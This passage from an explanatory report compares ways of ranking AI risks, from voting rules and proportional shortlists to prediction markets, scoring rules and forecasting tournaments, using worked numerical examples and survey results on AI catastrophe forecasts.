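The last two rows depend on more than the rankings. The approval row assumes that everyone approves their top two risks. If everyone approved only their favourite, loss of control would win, as it does under plurality. If only the 25 who favour false information approved a second risk, cyberattack would win with 60. The score row assumes that the 40 who favour loss of control give it 10 out of 10, false information 1 and cyberattack 0, while everyone else gives their first, second and third choices 6, 5 and 4. Loss of control then wins because the 40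 score it so highly. That is a good reason to put it first if everyone means the same thing by a 10, but a poor one if the 40 simply use bigger numbers for the same level of concern.

A flaw of the runoff is that people can get a worse result by voting than by abstaining. If 16 of the 40 people who fear loss of control had not voted, loss of control would have been eliminated with 24 votes. Those 24 votes would have moved to false information, which would have beaten cyberattack by 49 to 35. Because the 16 did vote, the winner was cyberattack, which they rank last, instead of false information, which they rank second.

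Condorcet methods can fail in a different way, by producing no winner. If equal numbers of voters rank three risks A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The group then needs a second rule. The Borda count can settle some deadlocks of this kind, but here it gives all three risks the same number of points.

### Similar risks and tactical ballots

Near-identical entries can split a plurality vote. If the organisers replace loss of control with "AI systems that resist shutdown" and "AI systems that seek power", and its 40 supporters divide 22 to 18, cyberattack now wins with 35 votes. The runoff result changes too, because the top two are now cyberattack and false information, and false information wins by 65 to 35. An instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest votes and transfers its votes, keeps the same winner in this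 case. The entry with 18 votes goes out first, its supporters move to the similar entry, and cyberattack wins as before.

Voters who expect vote splitting may not vote for their favourite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the 2000 American presidential election, in which many people who preferred Ralph Nader voted for their second choice, typically Al Gore.

Under the Borda count, adding a similar risk to the list can help a risk instead of hurting it. Suppose 60 panellists consider cyberattacks worse than engineered viruses, and 40 think the opposite. With only those two on the list, cyberattacks win. The organisers then add engineered bacteria, which everyone ranks just below viruses. Viruses now win with 140 points, against 120 for cyberattacks and 40 for bacteria.

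The 60 can reverse this by ranking tactically. If 21 of them put bacteria above viruses, against their real opinion, viruses fall to 119 points and cyberattacks win. But such tactics can backfire. In the first example, the 35 who favour cyberattack might try to beat false information by ranking it last. It would fall from 125 points to 90, but loss of control would rise from 80 to 115 and win, the result they want least.

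### What the theorems rule out

Two famous theorems show that no change of method can remove all these problems. Arrow's theorem concerns methods that turn individual rankings into a group ranking, which may contain ties. With at least three options and a finite number of voters (at least two), no method meets all of these conditions:

- It produces a group ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
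- If everyone ranks A above B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preference between any two options always becomes the group's preference.

The Borda count fails the third condition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, seven voters rank four options, and everyone puts X last. The Borda order is A, B, C, X. Four of the voters then move X up without changing their order of A, B and C, and the Borda order becomes C, B, A, X. A panel's top three risks could therefore reverse order if some members ranked a fourth risk higher, even if that risk still came last overall.

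For a risk panel, Arrow's theorem means that any reasonable way of combining rankings will sometimes make the order of two risks depend on a third, though some methods are still better than others. The theorem doesn't apply to methods that use ratings. If a panel averages ratings, opinions about a third risk don't affect the mean ratings of the other two, so their order stays the same. However, this works only if people keep the same scale in mind when the list of risks changes, and the mean is hard to interpret if people use the scale differently from one another.

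The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to voting methods that pick exactly one winner from any combination of rankings. If at least three options can win, then either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always wins, or a voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

The theorem guarantees only that at least one such situation exists, so it doesn't show how often tactical voting would work or whether anyone would try it. Panellists may have a motive to try, since a high rank could bring money to their own field. They also need to guess how everyone else will vote, and a Delphi exercise makes this easier by showing them earlier results. Using ratings instead doesn't remove the incentive. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a voter whose honest grades for three options are 2, 0 and 3 can make their favourite win by submitting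 1, 0 and 4.

### Filling a shortlist

Most groups need to choose several priorities. Suppose a panel must choose three, and 60 panellists approve risks A1, A2 and A3 while the other 40 approve B1, B2 and B3. If the panel picks the three risks with the most approvals, it picks all the A risks and none of the risks the 40 approved.

A proportional rule gives each group of voters a share of the places on the priority list that roughly matches its size. *Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules* (2017) describes one that the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, now called proportional approval voting. Each voter gives each possible list 1 point for the first risk on it that they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. The list with the most points wins.

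| List | Points from each of the 60 | Points from each of the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three A risks | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 | 0 | 110 |
| Two A, one B | 1 + 1/2 | 1 | 130 |
| One A, two B | 1 | 1 + 1/2 | 120 |
| Three B risks | 0 | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 | About 73 |

The mixed list with two A risks wins because a third A risk would add only 20 points (60 × 1/3), while the first B risk adds 40. When voters fall into separate camps like this, the rule gives the same result as the D'Hondt method, which many countries use to divide parliamentary seats among parties.

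Proportionality is one of several reasonable aims. In *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, Lackner and Skowron (2020) describe 66 voters who approve a, b and c, 33 who approve d, and one who approves e. If three options are chosen, the list a, b, c has the most approvals, while a, b, d roughly reflects the sizes of the two large groups. The list a, d, e includes an option that each voter approves, but gives one of the three places to an option only one voter approves. Lackner and Skowron consider all three lists sensible.

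A laptop can find the best list of five risks from 24 under proportional approval voting by checking all 42,504 possible lists. The common objection that finding the best list can take too long therefore hardly matters for a risk panel. The objection applies to larger problems, since *The Maximin Support Method* (2016) notes that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

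A more serious objection is that adding a place can remove a risk from the list. Suppose 30 panellists approve fraud and bias, 30 approve fraud and privacy, 20 approve only bias, and 20 approve only privacy. With one place, fraud wins with 60 points. With two places, bias and privacy together score 100, while fraud with either of them scores 95, so fraud drops off the list. A group that may later get money for an extra priority might prefer the sequential version of the rule, which fills one place at a time and never removes a risk it has chosen, although it gives weaker guarantees of proportionality.

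Voters can also gain by hiding their support for a risk that will win anyway. Suppose a panel of 100 is choosing two priorities. All 100 approve weapons, 55 also approve fraud, and the other 45 also approve bias. Weapons and fraud beat weapons and bias by 127.5 to 122.5. If 11 of the 45 pretend not to approve weapons, weapons and bias win by 117 to 116.5. But if everyone tried this, weapons would lose its place even though the whole panel considers it a priority.

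Approval ballots don't let voters say that two candidates should never win together, as Lackner and Skowron point out. A panellist might approve both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" but want only one on the list because they overlap. A proportional rule stops a camp from gaining extra places by adding near-copies of its favourite risk, but it may still fill that camp's places with two versions of the same danger.

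### The method of equal shares

The method of equal shares gives voters equal budgets to buy places on the list for the risks they support. Each risk costs one place, so with three places and 100 panellists, each panellist has 0.03 of a place to spend. A risk's supporters split its cost as equally as their remaining budgets allow. At each step, the method adds the risk for which the largest payment by any one supporter is smallest.

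In the 60–40 example, the method of equal shares first selects A1, which uses about 0.017 of a place from each of the 60 voters' shares. It then selects B1, which uses 0.025 from each of the 40. The 60 have 0.8 of a place left between them and the 40 have 0.2. Neither group has the full place needed to select another risk, so the third place stays empty. If the organisers fill it with the most approved remaining risk, they get two A risks and one B, the same mix as under proportional approval voting.

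Proportional approval voting and the method of equal shares can produce different results. *Beyond the Limits of Welfarism* (Baychkov, 2026) gives an example with 11 voters and three places. Proportional approval voting gives the third place to a candidate whom only two voters approve. The method of equal shares leaves that place empty because those two voters together have a budget of 6/11 of a place, which is not enough to fill it.

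If a committee has promised a top three, the organisers need another rule to fill any empty place, and that rule then decides part of the result. But an empty place also shows that no remaining risk has enough unused support to earn it. Baychkov adds that the payments can help explain the outcome, since voters can see which risks their share of the budget went to.

Both rules protect large groups from being ignored. Suppose 100 panellists are choosing three risks, and 34 of them approve the same risk but it misses the list. At least one of those 34 must then have approved another risk that made the list. This guarantee is fairly weak, since the other 33 could have approved none of the listed risks.

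A stronger test is whether the list is in the "core", meaning that no group could use its share of the places to choose a list that all its members prefer. A list of three A risks fails, because the 40 are entitled to one place and would all rather have B1 than nothing. Both mixed lists pass, so the test rules out giving the majority every place but does not determine whether the list should include one B risk or two.

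In May 2026, *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (Becker, Greger and Peters) still called it a central open question whether such a list always exists. By September, *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* had proved that it does. The same paper cites an earlier result that proportional approval voting always selects at least one list in the core when there are eight places or fewer, which covers most shortlists of risks.

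### Quadratic voting

Approval ballots record mild concern and deep alarm the same way. Quadratic voting, which the economist E. Glen Weyl developed, lets people spend units on extra votes, with each vote taking more units than the last. One vote takes 1 unit, two take 4, three take 9 and five take 25. The fifth vote alone takes 9 units, so people should keep adding votes only while they care enough to spend the units needed for the next one.

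Suppose each of 100 panellists gets 100 credits. Sixty of them care equally about four risks and spend 25 credits on each, which buys 5 votes per risk. The other 40 spend everything on a fifth risk and get 10 votes each. The fifth risk wins with 400 votes, against 300 for each of the others. If every vote had cost one credit, it would have won by 4,000 to 1,500. The rising price of votes therefore reduces, but does not remove, the influence of people who put everything on one risk.

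In Weyl's original version of quadratic voting, people pay for votes with real money, which the organisers then share out among the voters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Laurence and Sher raise two objections, both based on inequality of wealth. They argue that it is unclear whether quadratic voting produces more overall benefit than majority rule, and that any system for buying votes will struggle to seem legitimate.

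Giving everyone 100 credits keeps wealth from influencing the votes, but it also means the votes no longer measure how concerned people are overall, only how they divide their concern between risks. Credits are worthless outside the vote, so someone who considers every risk trivial will spend all 100 as readily as someone who is terrified.

Quadratic voting also rewards deals between voters. Suppose two panellists each care about a different risk, and each can buy 10 votes for their own risk with 100 credits. If they agree to support both risks, each can buy 7 votes for each risk with 98 credits, and both risks get 14 votes. Organisers can discourage such deals by keeping ballots secret, though friends may still trust each other to keep their side of the agreement.

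### Representing voters or finding the truth

Proportional rules give the 40 a place on the list because of their number, whether or not B1 is dangerous. That makes sense if the panel represents people who will live with the consequences. But if its job is to identify the most dangerous risks, a place given to a mistaken minority may be wasted.

Condorcet's jury theorem is the main mathematical argument for trusting the majority. It assumes that voters are more likely to be right than wrong and that they err independently. Suppose exactly one camp has identified the real dangers, each camp is equally likely to be right before the vote, and each panellist has an independent 60% chance of choosing correctly. If the panel splits 60 to 40, the odds that the majority is right are 1.5²⁰ to 1, or more than 3,000 to 1, so the group should fill the list with A risks.

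Those odds depend heavily on the panellists voting independently. Suppose the 100 panellists belong to five schools of thought with 20 members each, and everyone in a school votes alike. Then there are only five independent votes, three for A and two for B. The odds fall to 1.5 to 1, which is a 60% chance that the majority is right.

In that case a mixed list may be better even for a group that cares only about the truth. Suppose the first correct risk on the list is worth 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, because early work on a danger helps most. Three A risks then have an expected value of 0.6 × 1.83, or 1.1. Two A risks and one B risk have an expected value of 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 1, or 1.3, and one A and two B have 1.2. These values equal the proportional approval voting scores divided by 100. Proportional approval voting therefore works as a hedge when a camp's share of the votes roughly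 equals its chance of being right and each extra correct risk is worth less than the last. If each correct risk were worth the same, three A risks would still be best.

When voters rely on the same evidence, their votes may well be independent given that evidence. But the competence condition then becomes hard to meet, since people who share misleading evidence are more likely to be wrong than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence.

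It also describes a version of the theorem that allows for misleading evidence. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off at the chance that the shared evidence is helpful, plus half the chance that it is neither helpful nor misleading. For example, suppose the evidence on two risks is helpful 80% of the time and misleading the rest. Each panellist has a 70% chance of being right when it is helpful and a 30% chance when it is misleading, or 62% overall. A majority of 101 fully independent panellists would be right about 99% of the time. With shared evidence, the majority is right about 80% of the time, and adding a thousand more people would not improve that.

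The jury theorem also assumes that a question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote, so it suits the factual questions in a risk ranking better than the questions of value. A group could use expert judgement for the facts and a representative vote for the values, but a single ballot on "priorities" mixes the two.

### Public votes on AI risks

The Collective Intelligence Project held its pairwise vote on endings to a sentence about AI safety in June 2023, with 1,000 Americans whose age, sex, income and region matched the national population. The organisers ranked the endings by their ratio of wins to losses. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) gives these scores for some of the 136 endings:

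| What people wanted to make sure of (shortened) | Priority score |
|---|---|
| People understand AI and don't over-rely on it | 67 |
| There is enough regulation | 66 |
| AI can check facts, detect hate speech and violence, and refuse harmful questions | 64 |
| AI models face the same sort of regulation as nuclear weapons | 35 |
| Nobody regulates AI and it can "run wild" | 20 |

The organisers concluded that people want regulation and care more about good governance than about any specific risk. The votes strongly support the first conclusion, since the two lowest-scoring endings both favoured leaving AI alone. But regulation like that for nuclear weapons came third from last, so the result depends on what kind of regulation people had in mind. The top ending combines two concerns, lack of understanding and over-reliance, so a vote for it could reflect either.

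The second conclusion depends partly on how the organisers grouped the endings. They sorted them into 15 categories and ranked the categories by average score. Oversight, understanding and governance came first, followed by misuse, the highest-ranked risk category. "Cognitive impact", which covers effects on abilities such as critical thinking, came 12th, although over-reliance featured in the top ending. Cognitive impact had only three endings, while governance had 32, so moving a single ending could have changed its rank considerably.

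The organisers also limited what people could vote for by removing duplicates and proposals they could not act on, such as not developing AI at all. They had written 92 of the endings themselves, but the top five all came from the 44 that participants added. This may mean the original list missed what people cared about most, although the scores of late additions are less certain.

OpenAI agreed that over-reliance needs more thorough evaluation, and its staff met six of the participants, but the company did not commit to following the ranking.

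A smaller group of Swiss citizens discussed AI over four days in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers chose 40 people by a weighted draw from 177 volunteers. After hearing from experts, the participants held a "preference vote", whose rule the report doesn't give, and ended the first weekend with eight clusters of issues. On the third day they merged some and dropped one as a separate theme, which left five: the role of the state, access and education, work, tracing what AI produced, and responsible use. They then settled on proposals for each, voting where they disagreed.

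Merging similar issues before the final choice reduces vote-splitting, but it also makes the result depend on which issues people see as similar. Fighting cybercrime became one of two objectives under responsible use. None of the ten objectives was specifically about AI systems becoming too powerful or uncontrollable, although 63% of the 734 people in the organisers' earlier survey were very or extremely concerned about that. Taking part in the assembly may have changed members' minds, or they may have preferred problems that Swiss politicians could address. On average, members said they felt more favourable towards AI by the end.

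Some online votes are used to find statements that every group supports. In March 2026, 62 people used Polis, a tool that groups participants by their voting patterns, to vote on 20 statements about acceptable uses of AI. *Polis Deliberation Mirror* chose its leading statement by overall support and by support in the group that supported it least. That statement, that schools should teach children to question what AI tells them, had 94% support overall and 88% in the least supportive group. This approach would not help with the 60–40 panel, where every risk has zero support in one of the camps.

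More public deliberation may follow in Ireland, where a parliamentary committee has recommended a citizens' assembly on how the country should respond to AI (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Researchers could also test a proportional rule on existing votes. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to pick up to three top concerns, which in effect made their answers approval ballots with a limit of three. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality both reached the top five. If many of the same experts picked both, proportional approval voting might replace one of them with a risk picked by experts none of whose other picks made the top five. It would be more likely to keep both if different experts picked them.

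## Prediction markets and scored forecasts

Panellists lose nothing if the risk they vote for turns out to be harmless. In prediction markets and scored forecasts, people lose money or points when they are wrong, which gives them a reason to research a question and state what they really believe. These methods work best when somebody can eventually check the answer.

### How a price becomes a probability

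A prediction market trades contracts that pay out if an event happens. Suppose a contract costs 12 cents and pays $1 if an AI-assisted cyberattack cuts off power to a million people before the end of 2027. A trader who puts the chance at 20% expects each contract to pay 20 cents on average, and so expects to make $8 by buying 100 of them for $12. A trader who puts the chance at 5% can instead pay 88 cents for a contract that pays $1 if no such attack happens, which they would value at 95 cents.

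Each side keeps trading until it sees no profit at the current price or runs out of money. People then read a price of 12 cents as a 12% chance.

### How a scoring rule rewards honesty

On forecasting sites such as Metaculus, people state probabilities and earn points instead of trading. These sites therefore need a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score when they state the probability they believe. The best known is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

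The statistician David Aldous splits the expected score into two parts. If the true chance is p and a forecaster states q:

expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Nobody can avoid the first part, which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The second part is zero only if q equals p. Scoring people on the plain gap, without squaring it, would reward exaggeration. The table shows both rules for someone who believes the chance is 70%:

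| Stated forecast | Expected squared gap | Expected plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Prizes can undermine the incentive for honest forecasts that a proper scoring rule creates. If only the top few forecasters win money, a middling score earns nothing, so people may exaggerate their forecasts to stand out. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) warns of an even worse reward system, which pays forecasters for convincing their rivals of something false.

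The Brier score also reveals little about how well people forecast rare events. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000. Someone who says 0% does worse than an accurate forecaster by only a millionth of a point on average. A logarithmic score is stricter, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens. But if the disaster doesn't happen, as is likely, neither rule can show whether 1 in 1,000 was a better forecast than 1 in a million.

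### Risks with a clear, near and countable outcome

Prediction markets and scored forecasts favour risks that people can count soon, such as fraud losses or deaths in accidents. They work much less well for a slow loss of trust in information. A group that ranked risks by market price would therefore leave out any risk that nobody had turned into a market question.

Forecasts of countable outcomes can be accurate. The research group Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, predicted AI's progress during 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were less accurate about AI's effects on the world. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

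The same survey shows how a question with a countable answer can fail to measure the intended risk. Forecasters predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers from its models. They gave a 30% chance that its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from "medium" to "high", and it did. The question on persuasion was never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category.

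The exact wording of a question can also decide whether an event counts. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

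With enough work, researchers can define even a vague danger in measurable terms. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters and wrote 75 questions about events that would change people's minds about AI risk. One question covers AI systems taking control of people's lives through administration. Its answer is yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or pass one of several similar thresholds.

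About 20% of the questions from this interview process concerned harms caused by AI, compared with 7% on two popular forecasting platforms. Eight superforecasters then judged how much each answer would change their forecast of human extinction from AI. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platforms' most popular ones. The process was labour-intensive and eight judges is a small group, but the result suggests that popular questions are a poor guide to which risks matter.

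### Why a price can mislead

Many of the gravest AI risks lie decades away, and traders dislike tying up money for that long. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a catastrophe happens by 2050 costs 3 cents. A trader who is certain it won't happen can bet against it by paying 97 cents now to receive $1 in 24 years, a return of about 0.13% a year. The same 97 cents in a bond paying 4% would grow to about $2.49. Few people will make that bet, so the contract's price can stay too high. Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest on money in open trades.

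Bettors tend to overpay for unlikely winners, a pattern researchers have long observed in horse racing. This too would make small risks look larger than they are.

The prospect of extinction, by contrast, lowers prices. Nobody can collect on a contract that pays out after everyone has died, so a sensible trader would pay nothing for it, whatever the risk. A disaster that killed a tenth of the population might leave some winners alive, but the exchange might not survive, and the money might be worth little. Since some of these problems raise prices and others lower them, traders can't apply a standard correction.

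Prices also need not equal traders' average belief, as the economist Charles Manski showed in 2006. Suppose 100 traders have $9 each and stake all of it on whichever side they think is underpriced:

| | Traders' beliefs | Market price | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 10 traders say 90%, 90 say 5% | 10 cents | 13.5% |
| Risk B | 20 traders say 25%, 80 say 1% | 20 cents | 5.8% |

For risk A, the 10 worried traders spend $90 and get 900 contracts at 10 cents each. The other 90 traders spend $810 and get 900 opposite contracts at 90 cents each, so the two sides balance. The price would be the same if the worried traders put the probability at 11% instead of 90%. In Manski's model, a price of 10 cents is consistent with an average belief anywhere between 1% and 19%.

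B ranks first by market price, and A ranks first by average belief. Real traders are more cautious than the traders in this example, and they learn from one another's trades. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz argued in the same year that prices are usually close to the average belief when traders limit their stakes in plausible ways. The risk of a reversal is probably greatest when a few people are far more worried than the rest, as they often are about AI.

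Thin trading leaves odd prices uncorrected. A market on the play-money site Manifold, Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?*, had only 3,945 units of play money behind it in July 2025. It counted each death as $10 million of damage and gave these chances of an incident:

| By the end of | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
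| Chance | 15% | 34% | 45% | 53% | 55% | 71% |

These prices imply a 2% chance that the first such incident comes in 2029 and a 16% chance that it comes in 2030. This eightfold jump is hard to explain. A busy market would probably have removed it, because traders could profit by buying the 2029 contract and selling the 2030 one.

Real-money exchanges such as Polymarket and Kalshi have run contracts on which company will have the top-ranked AI model at the end of a month. These contracts settle quickly but provide little information about danger. Questions about catastrophe can stay open for most of a century. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reported that in 2023 Metaculus forecasters gave a 3.99% chance that by 2100 an AI failure would reduce the human population by more than 10%, and a 1.9% chance that one would cause extinction.

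Forecasters can earn a respectable score by copying the current forecast if the site displays it. A hundred forecasters may then represent only a few independent opinions, as with herding in a Delphi study. Markets reduce this problem because someone who agrees with the price has no reason to trade, but traders who mistake a random price movement for a sign of inside knowledge can still amplify it.

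### Conditional questions

A group that wants to know how far a policy would reduce a risk can be misled by comparing a forecast that assumes the policy with one that assumes no policy. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Governments might be more likely to require masks when a pandemic is severe, so a forecaster could expect more deaths with a mask rule than without one, while believing that masks save lives.

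AI policy has the same problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI turns out to be dangerous, and that governments adopt strict rules in 80% of the futures where it is dangerous and 10% of those where it is safe. Suppose also that the rules always halve the chance of catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe | If AI is dangerous | If AI is safe | Correct conditional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| With strict rules | 15% | 0.5% | 10.2% |
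| Without strict rules | 30% | 1% | 2.5% |

In these forecasts, the risk is four times as high when governments adopt the rules, but only because they mostly adopt them when AI is dangerous. The forecasts therefore do not show that the rules increase the risk.

Karger and colleagues recommend removing the confusion by asking what would happen if a government introduced the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same for the moment. But if the government doesn't introduce the policy, nobody can check the answer, so the forecasters need to be scored in some other way.

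### Scoring people against another panel

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. Organisers split forecasters with good track records into separate groups and score each person on how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to look for the true answer, each forecaster's best strategy is to look for it too.

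Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win $100 for a good Brier score, another for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each person's forecast, the Brier group did slightly better than the group rewarded for matching superforecasters.

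This shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people about as well as ordinary scoring, but not that it works for AI catastrophes. The forecasts covered less than a month, and the superforecasters people tried to match were accurate.

The main objection is that the method can reward conformity. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious research. Nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer, so a group could settle on any of the three.

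If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the research, and the prize is large enough, the only stable result is for all three to do it. But this argument also assumes that everyone who does the research expects the others to reach the same answer, and careful people reach very different answers on AI risk.

Private information causes another problem. Someone at an AI company who has seen unpublished test results might put a risk at 10% but expect the other panel to say 3%. They would score best by answering 3%. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they know. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the information, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. That might work for an obscure article, but not for confidential results that no outsider can find.

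### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its 2022 tournament for questions about years after 2030. From June to October, 169 experts and superforecasters forecast a wide range of threats to humanity. They first answered privately, and then experts discussed their forecasts with other experts, and superforecasters with other superforecasters. Next they joined mixed teams, and finally they looked at what other teams had said. They could revise their forecasts at each stage, and the organisers paid prizes for explanations that teammates found useful.

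Hadshar reports these final medians:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI kills more than 10% of people within five years** | | | |
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| **AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left)** | | | |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The definition of disaster can change which risk ranks first. Superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% versus 2.13%), but they considered extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons (0.38% versus 0.074%).

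Asking about money changed the order again. When superforecasters divided an extra $10,000 among the risks, AI got the largest share. When they divided $50 billion after the tournament, imagining that nobody was spending anything yet, nuclear weapons got the most. Hadshar suggests they saw AI as underfunded.

Months of discussion brought the two sides only slightly closer. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the private forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 had started at 0.5% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. The gap fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' forecast was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times at the start. Even this change may have been due to the news at the time rather than persuasion. In their journal article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views.

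A later project by the Forecasting Research Institute gave people who disagreed an even better chance to reach agreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the project, which brought together 22 people with opposing views. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and mostly understood each other's arguments, but hardly converged. The organisers also looked for events before 2030 that might settle the dispute. The most useful one would be expected to close only about one point of a 25-point gap.

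Much of the disagreement was about timing. The worried group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Asking only about this century would hide how much the two sides agree.

### How the tournament's forecasts fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% chance to the progress that occurred on four tests, and experts gave it 24.6%. AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

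Across all the subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rule of predicting that nothing would change.

The experts were less wrong about progress, but this is weak evidence that they are also right about catastrophe. The institute found almost no relationship between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. Agreement about progress would also not close the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AI could replace human workers by 2070, while the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%.

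People who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to be less worried. The top fifth of AI experts by reciprocal score, only five people, gave a median probability of 0.24% to AI causing human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community and often discuss forecasts together, so their scores may partly measure how well they know one another.

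### LEAP's forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked its LEAP panel about both moderate and extreme disasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%, and the public gave 35%.

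Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about this event, but in 2022 they were far less worried than experts about AI killing a tenth of humanity. Their scepticism seems to be about extreme outcomes, and they may well accept that AI will cause serious accidents.

The causes the panel expected form a rough ranking of risks. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

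LEAP also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, under two of its scenarios for AI progress (critics had disputed the wording of earlier ones). These are the experts' medians:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which fits the later dates, but by 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. As with the policy example, faster progress does not necessarily cause the difference, because rapid progress may also come with weaker regulation or fiercer international rivalry.

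### Why the Delphi panel's figure is higher

The MIT and Queensland experts gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The closest forecasts from the tournament and LEAP are mostly much lower:

| Group | Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.01% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | The same | 0.35% |
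| LEAP experts, 2026 | The same | 0.08% (slow progress) or 1% (rapid) |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI-driven event kills 50 people or costs $100 billion, by 2031 | About 16% |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | More than a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or comparable harm, by 2030 | 21.5% |

The 16% is an estimate. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that the event would happen by 2031, apparently assuming it happens by 2050, and a quarter of 62% is about 16%. If they weren't making that assumption, the figure is 25%.

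The difference in death-toll thresholds probably explains most of the gap between 21.5% and the figures of 1% or less. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, 800 times the death toll that counted as catastrophic in the Delphi study. LEAP's experts judged the smaller event 16 to 200 times as likely as the larger one, depending on the scenario. Saeri and colleagues also point to the threshold when they compare their results with the tournament's.

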